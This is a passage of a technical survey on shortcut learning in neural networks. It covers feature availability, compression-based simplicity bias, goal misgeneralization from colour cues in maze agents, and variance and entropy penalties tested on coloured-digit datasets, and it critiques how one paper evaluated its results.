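where $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. Far more weight settings should then implement a colour rule than a shape rule, so training is more likely to end at one. Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, however, so this argument needs support from trained networks.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for evidence that colour solutions take up the most space among possible weight settings. They trained networks to use one particular cue, shifted their weights by a random amount, and retrained them on images where all the cues agreed. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started near a solution for another cue increasingly switched to colour as the shift grew. These results fit the idea. The ranking of the other cues fits less well, because shape solutions withstood larger shifts than scale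 solutions although shape needs more parameters.

The same experiment with photographs of faces used ethnicity, gender and age as cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, but none of the three cues explained all their answers. The networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

### Availability with the noise held constant

Every cue in these experiments predicted the label perfectly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) also studied imperfect cues. They varied how well a feature predicts the label (*predictivity*) separately from how easily a model can extract it (*availability*). Lim and colleagues also use the term availability, but for a narrower, kernel-based measure.

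Their artificial data contain a shortcut $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$. Each is Gaussian within a class, with averages of $\pm\mu$ and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them within a class is 0.6. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the feature matches the label, so it depends only on $\mu$. A predictivity of 0.9, for example, requires $\mu = 1.28$. The model receives a vector of 100 numbers,

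$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing its noise-to-signal ratio. At $\alpha_s/\alpha_c = 64$, the shortcut's within-class variance in the input is 4,096 times that of the intended feature. If networks preferred features with low variance in absolute terms, they should avoid such a shortcut.

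To measure a preference, Hermann and colleagues test the trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. A model's *reliance* is how closely its answers follow the sign of the shortcut minus how closely they follow the sign of the intended feature, on a scale from −1 to +1. Since the best possible classifier may also use the shortcut, they subtract its reliance:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

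When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, nonlinear networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was the poorer predictor. One example network had a bias of 0.53. At an availability ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with the number of layers. The optimal classifier in this setting gives the intended feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut.

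Linear models had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to create a bias. Inverse-variance weighting predicts the result for linear models but not for nonlinear networks, whose preference changed although the noise-to-signal ratio stayed the same.

The paper supports the experiments with theorems about the tangent kernel. They show that a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $\alpha^2\mu^2$. This quantity is the feature's between-class variance in the input, which also determines what a linear model learns in its first steps. The theorem for linear networks gives equal sensitivity to both features, but this result is limited because the proof assumes that the within-class noise is close to zero. The data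 then lie almost on two points, and all linear classifiers that separate these points classify them identically. The experiments are better evidence that linear models are nearly unbiased, because they include noise.

In a version with images, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and availability was the number of pixels each shape covered. An 18-layer convolutional network relied more on the larger object's colour when both colours were equally predictive. When the shortcut object was four times as large as the other, the network relied more on its colour even when that colour was less predictive.

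Hermann and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds. As they made the background more predictive, the network's reliance on it grew much faster than an optimal classifier's. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background disagreed. A background is therefore more available when it is in colour and when it covers more of the picture.

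### How more data can change the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure predictive value and simplicity in the same unit, bits. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of $N$ pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender first describes a model, then transmits the information needed to recover the labels from its predictions. The expected total length is

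$$J(p,N) = L(p) + N\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and the second term is $N$ times its cross-entropy. The *minimum description length* principle selects the model with the smallest total. A simple model has an advantage when there are few pictures, but the cost of its errors grows with every picture.

In an invented example, a colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right for 75% of pictures. A digit rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and is always right. Encoding each label then takes 0.811 bits with the colour rule and none with the digit rule.

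| Number of pictures | Total for colour | Total for digit | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 861 bits | 2,000 bits | colour |
| 2,400 | 1,997 bits | 2,000 bits | almost equal |
| 10,000 | 8,163 bits | 2,000 bits | digit |

If colour were right for 95% of the pictures, each label would take only 0.286 bits to encode, and the digit rule would give the shorter total description at about 6,800 pictures. If every 3 is red and every 7 is green, the colour description stays shorter for any number of pictures. Arpit and colleagues' argument that more data does not help concerned a linear model. More data can help when a network has to learn to compute the intended feature, provided the shortcut makes errors.

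The true description length of a network is unknown, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from the learning curve. They train networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature is informative, and add up how much worse each network predicts new pictures than the final network does. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The estimate probably does not fully separate simplicity from low variance, because a jittered colour should take more examples to learn than a pure one.

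The experiments trained networks to classify handwritten digits as low or high. In the first, colour matched the label in 75% of the pictures, and the digit matched it in all of them. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit. When colour matched the label less often, networks switched to the digit with fewer training pictures. The noise here comes from colours that don't match the label rather than from variation in shade, but both make colour a worse predictor.

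The second experiment is close to the barcode case. Red meant "high" in half of the pictures and "low" in the other half, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The right-hand column of 32 black or white pixels showed which half a picture belonged to, with 50 random patterns for each half. A network that memorised all 100 patterns and combined them with colour could predict every label, whereas the digit matched the label in only 85% of pictures.

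With a moderate number of pictures, networks relied on the digit because it was simpler than the patterns, though noisier. With many more pictures, they switched to the patterns because these were free of noise. Here more data made the networks less robust, because the patterns could change in a new environment while the meaning of the digit would not.

Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point. All the networks had only two hidden layers, because the estimate requires training many networks from scratch. The theory also takes each feature's learning curve as given, so it predicts which feature a network will use but doesn't explain why the network learns colour from so few examples.

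### Preferences that change with the network

The preference can change even when the data stay the same. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute, for example by how much a compression algorithm can shorten a list of their outputs. Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With some other activation functions, such as tanh or a sine wave, larger weights led to more complex functions.

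Teney and colleagues then trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a strip of uniform brightness beside it. The target was a number proportional to the digit. The brightness indicated the same number, except in 3% of the training pictures, where it was random. They multiplied the signal by a constant before each activation function, which has the same effect on the function as scaling up the weights.

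With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, a small constant made the network rely on brightness. The network recognised the digit best with an intermediate constant, and worse with larger ones. In this account, simplicity depends on the network, so the same strip can be the preferred feature in one network but not in another.

The complexity a network prefers does not seem to depend on its exact starting weights. In a separate test, Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks first on a complex function and then on a simpler one, and traces of the complex function eventually disappeared. They conclude that the architecture and the typical size of the signals determine the preferred complexity, which shows both before and after training.

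Chance can also determine which feature a network learns. Earlier researchers found that agents trained by trial and error to reach a yellow line in a maze usually went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find the cause.

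Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image. An agent that detects the line only through the green channel gets no signal from a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When the test used a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, so their apparent preference for yellow was often a preference for one channel.

On a black background, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred red and green lines, although their training differed only in the random seed. With textured backgrounds, more agents behaved as if they used the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures affect the channels unevenly. If so, noise influenced which of two equally simple features an agent learned, and without noise the choice was random.

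The choice of channel does not fully explain the agents' preferences. Their preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the gem and a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to recognise the shape.

A 2026 comparison of 37 text features found regular patterns in which features language models follow. Two features always occurred together in training, for example Spanish with computer code in one class and English with prose in the other. The test then separated them to show which one the model followed. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, the experimenters fitted one strength score to each feature and could then predict which of two features a model would follow in 92% of the pairs they had left out.

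However, the ranking depended on the method. Linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations mostly followed the feature with the larger average difference between classes, but this difference was much worse at predicting which feature fine-tuned models followed. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often shifted fine-tuned models towards it but had little effect on the linear classifiers. An AI system carried out most of the work, and the human who designed it thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

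### Penalising overlap with a simple model

If shortcuts are usually simpler than intended features, a simple model can help to find them. Vasudeva and colleagues first train a simple model $M_s$ on the task. They then train a larger model $M$ with a penalty on the information that the two models' predictions share:

$$\min_M\; L(M) + \lambda\, I(M;M_s\mid Y)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss and $I(M;M_s\mid Y)$ is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much about one model's prediction can be inferred from the other's when the label is known. We condition on the label because two accurate models always agree to some extent. If the larger model's output still varies with the simple model's output among the 3s alone, the two probably use the same feature.

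The paper's theory uses independent Gaussian features and defines a simple model as one that uses a single feature. This makes all features equally simple, so the theory is about noise, although the method targets simplicity. The model uses the feature with the largest squared class average relative to its variance. (The paper compares the average itself with the variance, which ranks the features the same way only when their class averages are equal.)

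The effect on the earlier worked example is easy to calculate. Colour had a variance of 0.01 and shape 0.25, and the best linear classifier gave colour 25 times the weight of shape. If the shared information may not exceed $\tfrac12\log(1+c^2)$, the theorem gives

$$\frac{w_{\text{shape}}}{w_{\text{colour}}} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{colour}}}{\sigma_{\text{shape}}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, shape gets twice the weight of colour. Accuracy on test images with random colours rises from 50% to about 92%, even though colour matched the label in every training example. Unlike margin control and resampling, this penalty doesn't need training examples that break the shortcut.

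The penalty needs colour to vary somewhat within each class. If every 3 is exactly the same red, colour adds no information once the label is known, so a model can use it without sharing any conditional information with the simple model. In practice, the method compares predicted probabilities, and a simple model's probabilities also vary with the strokes of the digit, so the penalty would act partly on shape. In an artificial task where a simple and a complex feature both separated the classes perfectly, the method did lead a network to use both.

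The table compares the percentage accuracy of the method with that of ordinary training and Just Train Twice. The accuracies are for coloured digits with the shortcut reversed, the worst group in each of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, a set of tissue scans that may contain tumours.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Vasudeva and colleagues |
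|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-coloured MNIST | 16.4 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| The same with a second shortcut, a patch | 14.0 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 75.3 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 |

On environment-coloured MNIST, the simple model was linear and clearly used colour, since its accuracy fell from 84.9% in training to 10.7% in the test environment. The final model reached 68.9% there, not far below the 75% a model reading the digits perfectly would reach. But where the shortcut still worked, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 88.6%.

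The choice of simple model matters. On Waterbirds, a linear model was too weak to recognise the background, while large pretrained networks also learned to recognise the birds. A small convolutional network worked best. For the three benchmarks with worst-group figures, Vasudeva and colleagues chose the settings using validation data with group labels, so the method relied partly on knowledge of the shortcut.

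The paper attributes the weaker result on CelebA to the similar complexity of the two features, gender and hair colour, which a small network recognised with 88.3% and 84.3% accuracy respectively. The method still raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points over ordinary training, so a large difference in complexity does not seem necessary for it to help.

The method depends on the simpler feature being the unreliable one. In the pixel-pattern task of Marty and colleagues, the digit is the simpler feature and the patterns are unreliable. A simple model would therefore learn the digit, and the penalty would push the larger network towards the patterns.

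## A penalty on within-class variance and its test on coloured digits

Vasudeva and colleagues' penalty helps only if the unreliable feature is the simpler one. Arpit and colleagues' entropy penalty relies instead on the assumption that unreliable features vary more within a class than reliable ones. In pictures of camels, for example, the background may change but the camel is always present, so a network that avoids variable features should learn the camel. The assumption fails when each class has a single colour. For a linear model, one can calculate exactly what the penalty does in that case.

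### From entropy to variance

The penalty comes from the *information bottleneck*, a principle that a representation should keep what it needs to predict the label and discard everything else about the input. Write $f(X)$ for the network's representation of a picture $X$, $Y$ for the label and $H$ for entropy. For a network without internal randomness, Arpit and colleagues reduce the principle to minimising

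$$H(Y\mid f(X)) + \beta\,H(f(X))$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known, and ordinary cross-entropy training already reduces it. The second term is the entropy of the representation over all pictures, which is usually too hard to compute. But the entropy of the representation equals $H(f(X)\mid Y) - H(Y\mid f(X)) + H(Y)$, and $H(Y)$ is fixed by the data, so the objective is the same, up to a constant, as

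$$(1-\beta)\,H(Y\mid f(X)) + \beta\,H(f(X)\mid Y)$$

This version needs only the entropy within each class. For a Gaussian representation, by the earlier formula, lowering the within-class variance lowers this entropy.

At $\beta = 1$ the classification term disappears from this formula, and above 1 the formula would reward wrong predictions. The objective that Arpit and colleagues go on to analyse avoids the problem by keeping the classification loss at full strength. For a linear model $f_\theta(x) = \theta\cdot x$, it is

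$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f_\theta(x)-y)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(f_\theta(x)\mid y) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

The three terms are the squared error, the within-class variance of the output and weight decay. (The paper writes the middle term as an exponential of the entropy and leaves out a factor of 2 in the exponent, but its proofs use the variance.)

### Two artificial datasets

Arpit and colleagues solve this objective for two artificial datasets. In both, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the features are independent of each other within each class.

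In dataset A, the features differ in how often they agree with the label. Feature $x_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Its mean is $y$ with probability $p_i$ and $-y$ otherwise. A feature with $p_i = 1$ always agrees with the label, and one with $p_i = 0.5$ carries no information. The paper assumes that features with $p_i$ near 0.5 are the ones that will change in testing. The average of the feature in class +1 is $2p_i-1$, and its within-class variance is $\sigma^2+4p_i(1-p_i)$. Theorem 1 gives the best weights as

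$$\theta^\ast = M^{-1}(2p-1), \qquad M = \Sigma + \lambda I + \beta\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\sigma^2+4p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the average product of each pair of features. (The theorem as printed has the absolute value of $2p-1$, but the proof arrives at the signed value, so features that usually disagree with the label can get negative weights.)

In dataset B, every feature has the mean $y$, and only the noise differs. The variance of $x_i$ is $\sigma^2$ with probability $p_i$ and $k\sigma^2$ otherwise, which makes its within-class variance $v_i = \sigma^2(p_i+k(1-p_i))$. With $k = 10$, the noisiest features have ten times the variance of the cleanest. Theorem 2 gives

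$$\theta^\ast = M^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad M = \Sigma + \lambda I + \beta\,\mathrm{diag}(v_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In both theorems the penalty adds more to the diagonal of $M$ for a noisier feature, which reduces that feature's weight.

The theorems assume many features, so that their weighted sum is close to Gaussian. The proof uses this assumption only to replace the entropy with a variance. If the penalty is on the variance itself, the formulas hold for any number of features, including two.

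Arpit and colleagues tested whether networks behave in the same way by training a linear model and a network with three hidden layers on 15,000 examples from each dataset. They measured sensitivity to each feature as the average size of the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, scaled so that the largest value was 1. On dataset A, the penalty pushed sensitivity towards zero for all features except those with $p_i$ close to 0 or 1, more strongly in the network. On dataset B, it made both models less sensitive to the high-variance features.

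### What the penalty does to a low-variance shortcut

One can get an explicit formula for the weights from theorem 2. In dataset B, the average product of two different features is 1, and the average square of feature $i$ is $1+v_i$. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero then gives, for each feature,

$$\left((1+\beta)v_i+\lambda\right)\theta_i = 1-\sum_j\theta_j$$

The right-hand side is the same for all features, so

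$$\theta_i \propto \frac{1}{(1+\beta)v_i+\lambda}$$

The squared error already includes the within-class variance of the output, and the penalty adds $\beta$ times it, so the variance has a total coefficient of $1+\beta$.

The table applies the formula to the worked example, where the variance is 0.01 for colour and 0.25 for shape. It gives the ratio of colour's weight to shape's weight.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ | Limit for large $\beta$ |
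|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 13.6 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 3.4 | 25 |

In every row with weight decay, the penalty makes the classifier rely more on colour. With $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty, the classifier is right on 32% of test pictures when all the colours are reversed. This accuracy falls to 18% at $\beta = 1$ and close to zero at $\beta = 10$. In the other two rows, colour's weight is so large that the accuracy is near zero even without the penalty.

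The first row is constant because the penalty only shrinks the output there. At $\beta = 10$, the average output for class +1 drops from 0.99 to 0.90, but every picture keeps its predicted class. In general, dividing the denominator by $1+\beta$ leaves $v_i+\lambda/(1+\beta)$, so adding the penalty to a linear model has the same effect on the predicted classes as dividing the weight decay by $1+\beta$. At most, the penalty restores the inverse-variance weighting that a fully trained model without weight decay already has.

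The penalty can therefore help where weight decay causes the network to rely on the shortcut. In the two-feature example based on Bombari and Mondelli's work, the label depended only on shape, and a weight decay of 0.1 gave colour 0.17 times the weight of shape. A penalty with $\beta = 9$ on the variance of the output at a fixed label would act like reducing the weight decay to 0.01, where the ratio is 0.02. In the worked example, however, the same change favours colour, because colour is the cleaner measurement of the label.

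If the features have different class averages $m_i$, the weight of each becomes proportional to $m_i/((1+\beta)v_i+\lambda)$, a formula that also covers dataset A. For example, three features that agree with the label in 100%, 90% and 60% of cases, with very little other noise and $\lambda = 1$, have weights in the ratio 1 : 0.59 : 0.10 without the penalty and 1 : 0.16 : 0.02 at $\beta = 10$. The first feature could be a colour that matches the label in every training picture, which makes it the most reliable feature by the criterion used for dataset A. If the second is an imperfect shape score, the penalty removes most of the influence shape had.

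### Why the unpenalised models looked flat

On dataset B, the models trained without the penalty were about equally sensitive to all the features, which seems to contradict inverse-variance weighting. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$ and $k = 10$, the variances run from 0.001 to 0.01. At Arpit and colleagues' weight decay of 0.00001, the formula predicts almost ten times as much weight on the cleanest feature as on the noisiest.

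The likely reason is that training was short, lasting 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Early in training, the weights all grow at nearly the same rate because all the features have the same class averages. Once the sum of the weights is close to 1, the remaining gradients come from variances of at most 0.01 and are very small. Stopping gradient descent after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ has roughly the effect of a weight decay of $1/(\eta t)$, which here is about 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives the cleanest feature only 1.009 times the weight of the noisiest.

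This estimate is rough because Arpit and colleagues trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. If it is about right, it also explains why the penalty had a visible effect in the same experiment. With an effective weight decay of 1, a large $\beta$ produces a difference that plain training would have produced only after many more steps. For example, at $\beta = 1{,}000$ the cleanest feature gets 5.5 times the weight of the noisiest.

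The flat curves are therefore weak evidence that plain maximum likelihood ignores variance.

### The penalty inside a network

In a deep network, Arpit and colleagues apply the penalty to the first hidden layer, before its activation function. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of that layer's values for picture $x$, and $\mu_k$ its average over class $k$. The penalty is

$$R = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\|h(x)-\mu_k\|^2 \mid y=k\right]$$

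with averages over each batch of training pictures standing in for the expectations.

Penalising the last layer did not help. Arpit and colleagues note that entropy cannot rise from one layer to the next, so low entropy in the last layer does not guarantee low entropy in the first. They conjecture that surplus information can therefore enter the network and may have a larger effect once the data shift. A simpler possible explanation is that a network that classifies by colour can map both colours of a class to the same output. Its last layer then varies as little within the class as that of a network that classifies by shape, so a penalty there does not favour shape over colour. The first layer is a linear function of the pixels, so it usually cannot merge two different colours without also losing the distinction between classes.

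The network can lower the penalty without discarding any information. Halving the first layer's weights divides the variance by four, and later layers can double the signal to compensate. Nothing except weight decay prevents this. The penalty probably works because its gradient shrinks the weights fastest along the directions in which the pixels vary most within a class, so the network then has to learn to classify from what is left.

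The penalty could favour shape even when each class has a single colour, contrary to what the paper's remark and the linear formula imply. A convolutional network produces one vector for every position in a picture, and Arpit and colleagues pool all positions of all pictures in a class before computing the variance. The difference between ink and background within one picture therefore counts as within-class variance. Suppose every 3 is drawn in the same red on black and covers 100 of the picture's 784 pixels. A unit that outputs 1 on red and 0 on black has a variance of 0.11, although every 3 has the same colour. A unit that responds only at the edges of strokes outputs 0 in uniform areas and may have a lower variance. Only an experiment could show whether the penalty would then favour shape.

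*SHADE* (Blot, Robert and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier penalty that also reduces the entropy of representations within a class, but at every layer. It does not need the Gaussian assumption. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all continuous distributions with the same variance, so reducing the variance always lowers an upper limit on the entropy.

Blot and colleagues assume that each unit detects a pattern that is either present or absent, and penalise how far the unit's value is from its average in the state it seems to be in. They do not compute the variance class by class because, with a thousand classes, a batch contains too few pictures of each. If half the 3s are red and half are blue, a unit that outputs 5 for red and 0 for everything else has a variance of 6.25 within that class, so the penalty of Arpit and colleagues would discourage it. *SHADE* would hardly penalise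 it, because the unit is always close to one of its two averages. A network could therefore still use colour as a shortcut, with little penalty, when a class has several fixed colours.

Blot and colleagues tested their penalty on MNIST-M, a version of MNIST with colours and textures in both digit and background. With fewer than 1,000 training pictures, it raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points. Colour in MNIST-M varies widely within each class and is irrelevant to the digit, and a variance penalty should work best under these conditions. Because the training and test pictures came from the same distribution, the result shows that the penalty can remove a nuisance, but not that it can remove a shortcut.

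### Two-colour MNIST and seven other methods

To test their penalty against a shortcut, Arpit and colleagues built two-colour MNIST. They converted each MNIST picture to pure black and white, then gave each digit class two random colours for the ink and two for the background. Each picture randomly received one of its class's ink colours and one of its background colours, plus pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. They used 54,000 pictures for training and 6,000 with the same colours for validation. The 10,000 test pictures had new ink and background colours that did not depend on the digit, so a network that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time.

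Colouring the background as well as the ink makes every colour cue vary within each class. The penalty requires this because it is supposed to remove features that vary. If all backgrounds had the same colour, or each class had its own single background colour, the background would be another feature with almost no within-class variance.

The experiment compared the penalty with seven other ways of training a 56-layer convolutional network.

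| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plain maximum likelihood | minimises cross-entropy alone |
| Variational information bottleneck | adds noise to a late representation and limits the information it carries |
| Clean logit pairing | penalises differences between the output scores of different pictures |
| Adversarial training | trains on pictures with the most harmful small pixel changes |
| Adversarial logit pairing | also draws together the scores of original and changed pictures |
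| Gaussian input noise | adds random noise to the pixels |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | recalculates the network's normalisation averages on the test pictures |

The seven methods reached nearly 100% accuracy on the validation set but stayed close to chance on the test set. Arpit and colleagues tried several settings for each, including 12 for adversarial training and 15 for adversarial logit pairing.

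The way the methods work explains most of these failures. Adversarial training changed each colour channel by at most 20/255, or 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random colours differ by a third in each channel on average, so these changes could seldom turn one class's colours into another's. The random noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.3 in each pixel, but averaging over 100 inked pixels reduces this to 0.03, so the colour remains easy to identify.

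Clean logit pairing is the method most similar to the entropy penalty. Arpit and colleagues prove that it minimises the entropy of the output scores if these are Gaussian. But it penalises the variance over all pictures, which includes the separation between classes, and it acts on the last layer, where it mainly makes the outputs smaller, much like the squared penalty of Puli and colleagues. The squared penalty needs training pictures on which the shortcut fails, and two-colour MNIST has none.

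Arpit and colleagues were surprised that the variational information bottleneck failed, since it derives from the same principle as their own method. They suggest that it has the same problem as a penalty on the last layer, or that the upper bound it minimises is too loose. The first suggestion fits the explanation above, because a network that relies on colour can have a late representation that contains only the class.

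### How accurate the penalised network was

With the entropy penalty, the network was no longer near chance. Arpit and colleagues also tested one network trained on two-colour MNIST on ordinary MNIST, MNIST-M and SVHN (photographed house numbers), without further training.

| Test set | Reported accuracy | Same figure as a count | 95% interval for such a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour MNIST, new colours | 96.88% | 124 of 128 | 92–99% |
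| MNIST | 93.75% | 120 of 128 | 88–97% |
| MNIST-M | 85.94% | 110 of 128 | 79–91% |
| SVHN | 60.94% | 78 of 128 | 52–69% |

The last two columns are there because all four accuracies are exact multiples of 1/128, and the batch size was 128. If the accuracies came from whole test sets of 10,000 or more pictures, the probability of this would be about one in 40 million. A probable cause is that the evaluation script in the published code, *corr based prediction*, restarts the test set at every step of its loop without shuffling it, so it reads the first batch repeatedly. The reported accuracies therefore probably describe only the first 128 pictures of each test set.

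This widens the uncertainty, but the main result still holds because even 92% is far above 10%. The SVHN figure is much less certain, though still well above chance.

The way the settings were chosen is a more serious limitation. To compare methods, Arpit and colleagues recorded the best accuracy each training run reached on the shifted test set. For the other digit collections, they hand-picked a network that did well on all three and used the shifted two-colour MNIST test set to decide when to stop training. All four figures in the table are therefore best cases. Someone with only the training and validation sets could not have chosen this network, because a network that relies on colour also gets almost 100% on them. Arpit and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more work on how to select models when the test data differ from the training data.

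The comparison between the methods is more reliable than the figures themselves, because the other seven methods had the same advantage of being scored by their best accuracy on the shifted test set and still failed.

The penalty worked only under certain conditions. When Arpit and colleagues used it to train a network on SVHN, the network did not do well on the other collections. They think the penalty needs a large difference in variance or correlation between the reliable and unreliable features, which SVHN may lack. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their averages in the training data, made the test accuracy swing widely from epoch to epoch. Recalculating those averages on the test pictures fixed this, but requires access to the pictures in advance.

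The paper reports no network trained with one colour per class. The claim that models would prioritise such a colour is based on dataset B, where it is correct for linear models with weight decay. The sample commands in *corr based prediction* also use only the two-colour dataset. It is unknown how much accuracy a network trained with the penalty would lose if each class had a single colour, or whether pooling over positions would prevent that loss.

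### Varying the colours of a cue

The design of two-colour MNIST suggests giving a shortcut more variety within each class, which makes it easier to remove with a penalty on features that vary within a class. To calculate how much variety a second colour adds in one colour channel of the ink, suppose each class has $n$ colours whose channel values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the between-class variance is then $1/(12n)$, and the within-class variance is $(1-1/n)/12$ from the colours plus 0.0016 from pixel noise.

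| Colours per class | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Between ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.083 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.11 |

The first extra colour makes by far the largest difference. It increases the within-class variance about 27-fold and halves the between-class variance.

We can calculate how this affects the accuracy of a linear classifier with a weight decay of 1, using the values for colour and shape from the first table and a second colour that scores ±0.3 instead of ±0.8.

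| Colours per class | Penalty $\beta$ | Weight of colour ÷ weight of shape | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.65 | near 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.08 | near 0% |
| 1 | very large | 6.4 | near 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.07 | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.88 | 52% |
| 2 | very large | 0.61 | 73% |

With one colour, a stronger penalty moves weight towards colour, but with two it moves weight towards shape. Even with two colours, a very strong penalty leaves some weight on colour, although a classifier that used shape alone would be right 99% of the time. The deep network did much better on two-colour MNIST than this calculation suggests. Its test colours were random and new, which is easier than colours that consistently indicate the wrong class, and its penalty acted on pixels instead of two ready-made scores.

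Without the penalty, a network trained by plain maximum likelihood still relied on colour in two-colour MNIST, where the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is about 1, compared with 52 for a single colour. Each class had only four combinations of ink and background, so each combination appeared in more than 1,000 training pictures, and a nonlinear network could easily learn them all. Low variance is therefore not necessary for an ordinary network to learn a colour shortcut. This is consistent with the earlier finding that coloured digits are hardest when the colours vary least, because in those datasets more variance also meant more overlap between the classes.

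Colour stops being a shortcut only when the same colours appear in every class. If the colour of each training picture is drawn independently of the label, the between-class variance of colour is zero, and the best weight for colour is zero with or without a penalty. Recolouring only some of the pictures also helps. With two classes, giving a fifth of the training pictures a random colour produces 10% exceptions. In the worked example with least squares, this reduced the weight of colour from 25 times the weight of shape to about half the weight of shape.

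To use random recolouring, the designer must know that colour is the shortcut and be able to change it without changing the intended feature. Both are easy with digits on a plain background. In photographs, changing the colour can destroy useful information, for instance if the task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe. The entropy penalty has neither requirement, but it only works if the shortcut varies more than the intended feature. *Conditional entropy minimization principle* (2022) later used the same kind of penalty on data from several sources, where differences between the sources give additional information about which features are unreliable.

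### Rewarding variable features instead

The opposite proposal is to make the representation more variable. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*, subtract the entropy of the features from the loss instead of adding it:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} - \lambda_H\,H(r)$$

Here $r$ is the output of the last layer before the classifier and $\lambda_H$ sets the size of the reward. The aim is to train on coarse labels and still recover finer ones. In one experiment, Baena and colleagues trained the network only on whether a person in a photograph was older or younger than 36, then tried to estimate the exact age from the network's features.

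With plain cross-entropy, the error in the estimated age fell and then rose, while the classification error stayed about the same. The entropy of the features fell during the same period. With the reward, the age error reached a lower value and stayed there. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, did not prevent the loss of information.

Baena and colleagues explain the loss through the gradient of cross-entropy. They treat the features as a random draw given the picture, and show that the gradient increases the probability of features in proportion to how strongly the classifier associates them with the right label. This produces the margin growth described earlier, which continues until the features collect at two extremes. The entropy reward adds a term that discourages common feature values, so the network keeps features that are less discriminative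 as long as they don't harm the classification.

In the linear model, rewarding within-class variance means making $\beta$ negative, which strengthens weight decay. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.1$, setting $\beta = -0.9$ gives colour 1.24 times the weight of shape instead of 3.2 times. This raises the accuracy on reversed colours from near zero to 32%. As $\beta$ approaches −1, the weights become equal and the accuracy approaches 50%, so the reward reduces the model's preference for colour, the cleaner feature, but does not make it prefer shape.

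Baena and colleagues reward the total entropy, which includes the separation between the classes. With two classes, this separation adds at most 0.69 nats, because the representation cannot carry more information about the label than the label contains. Any further entropy has to come from differences within a class. If every 3 is the same red, colour cannot provide these differences, so the network has to represent something else, such as the shape of the digit or the slant of the handwriting.

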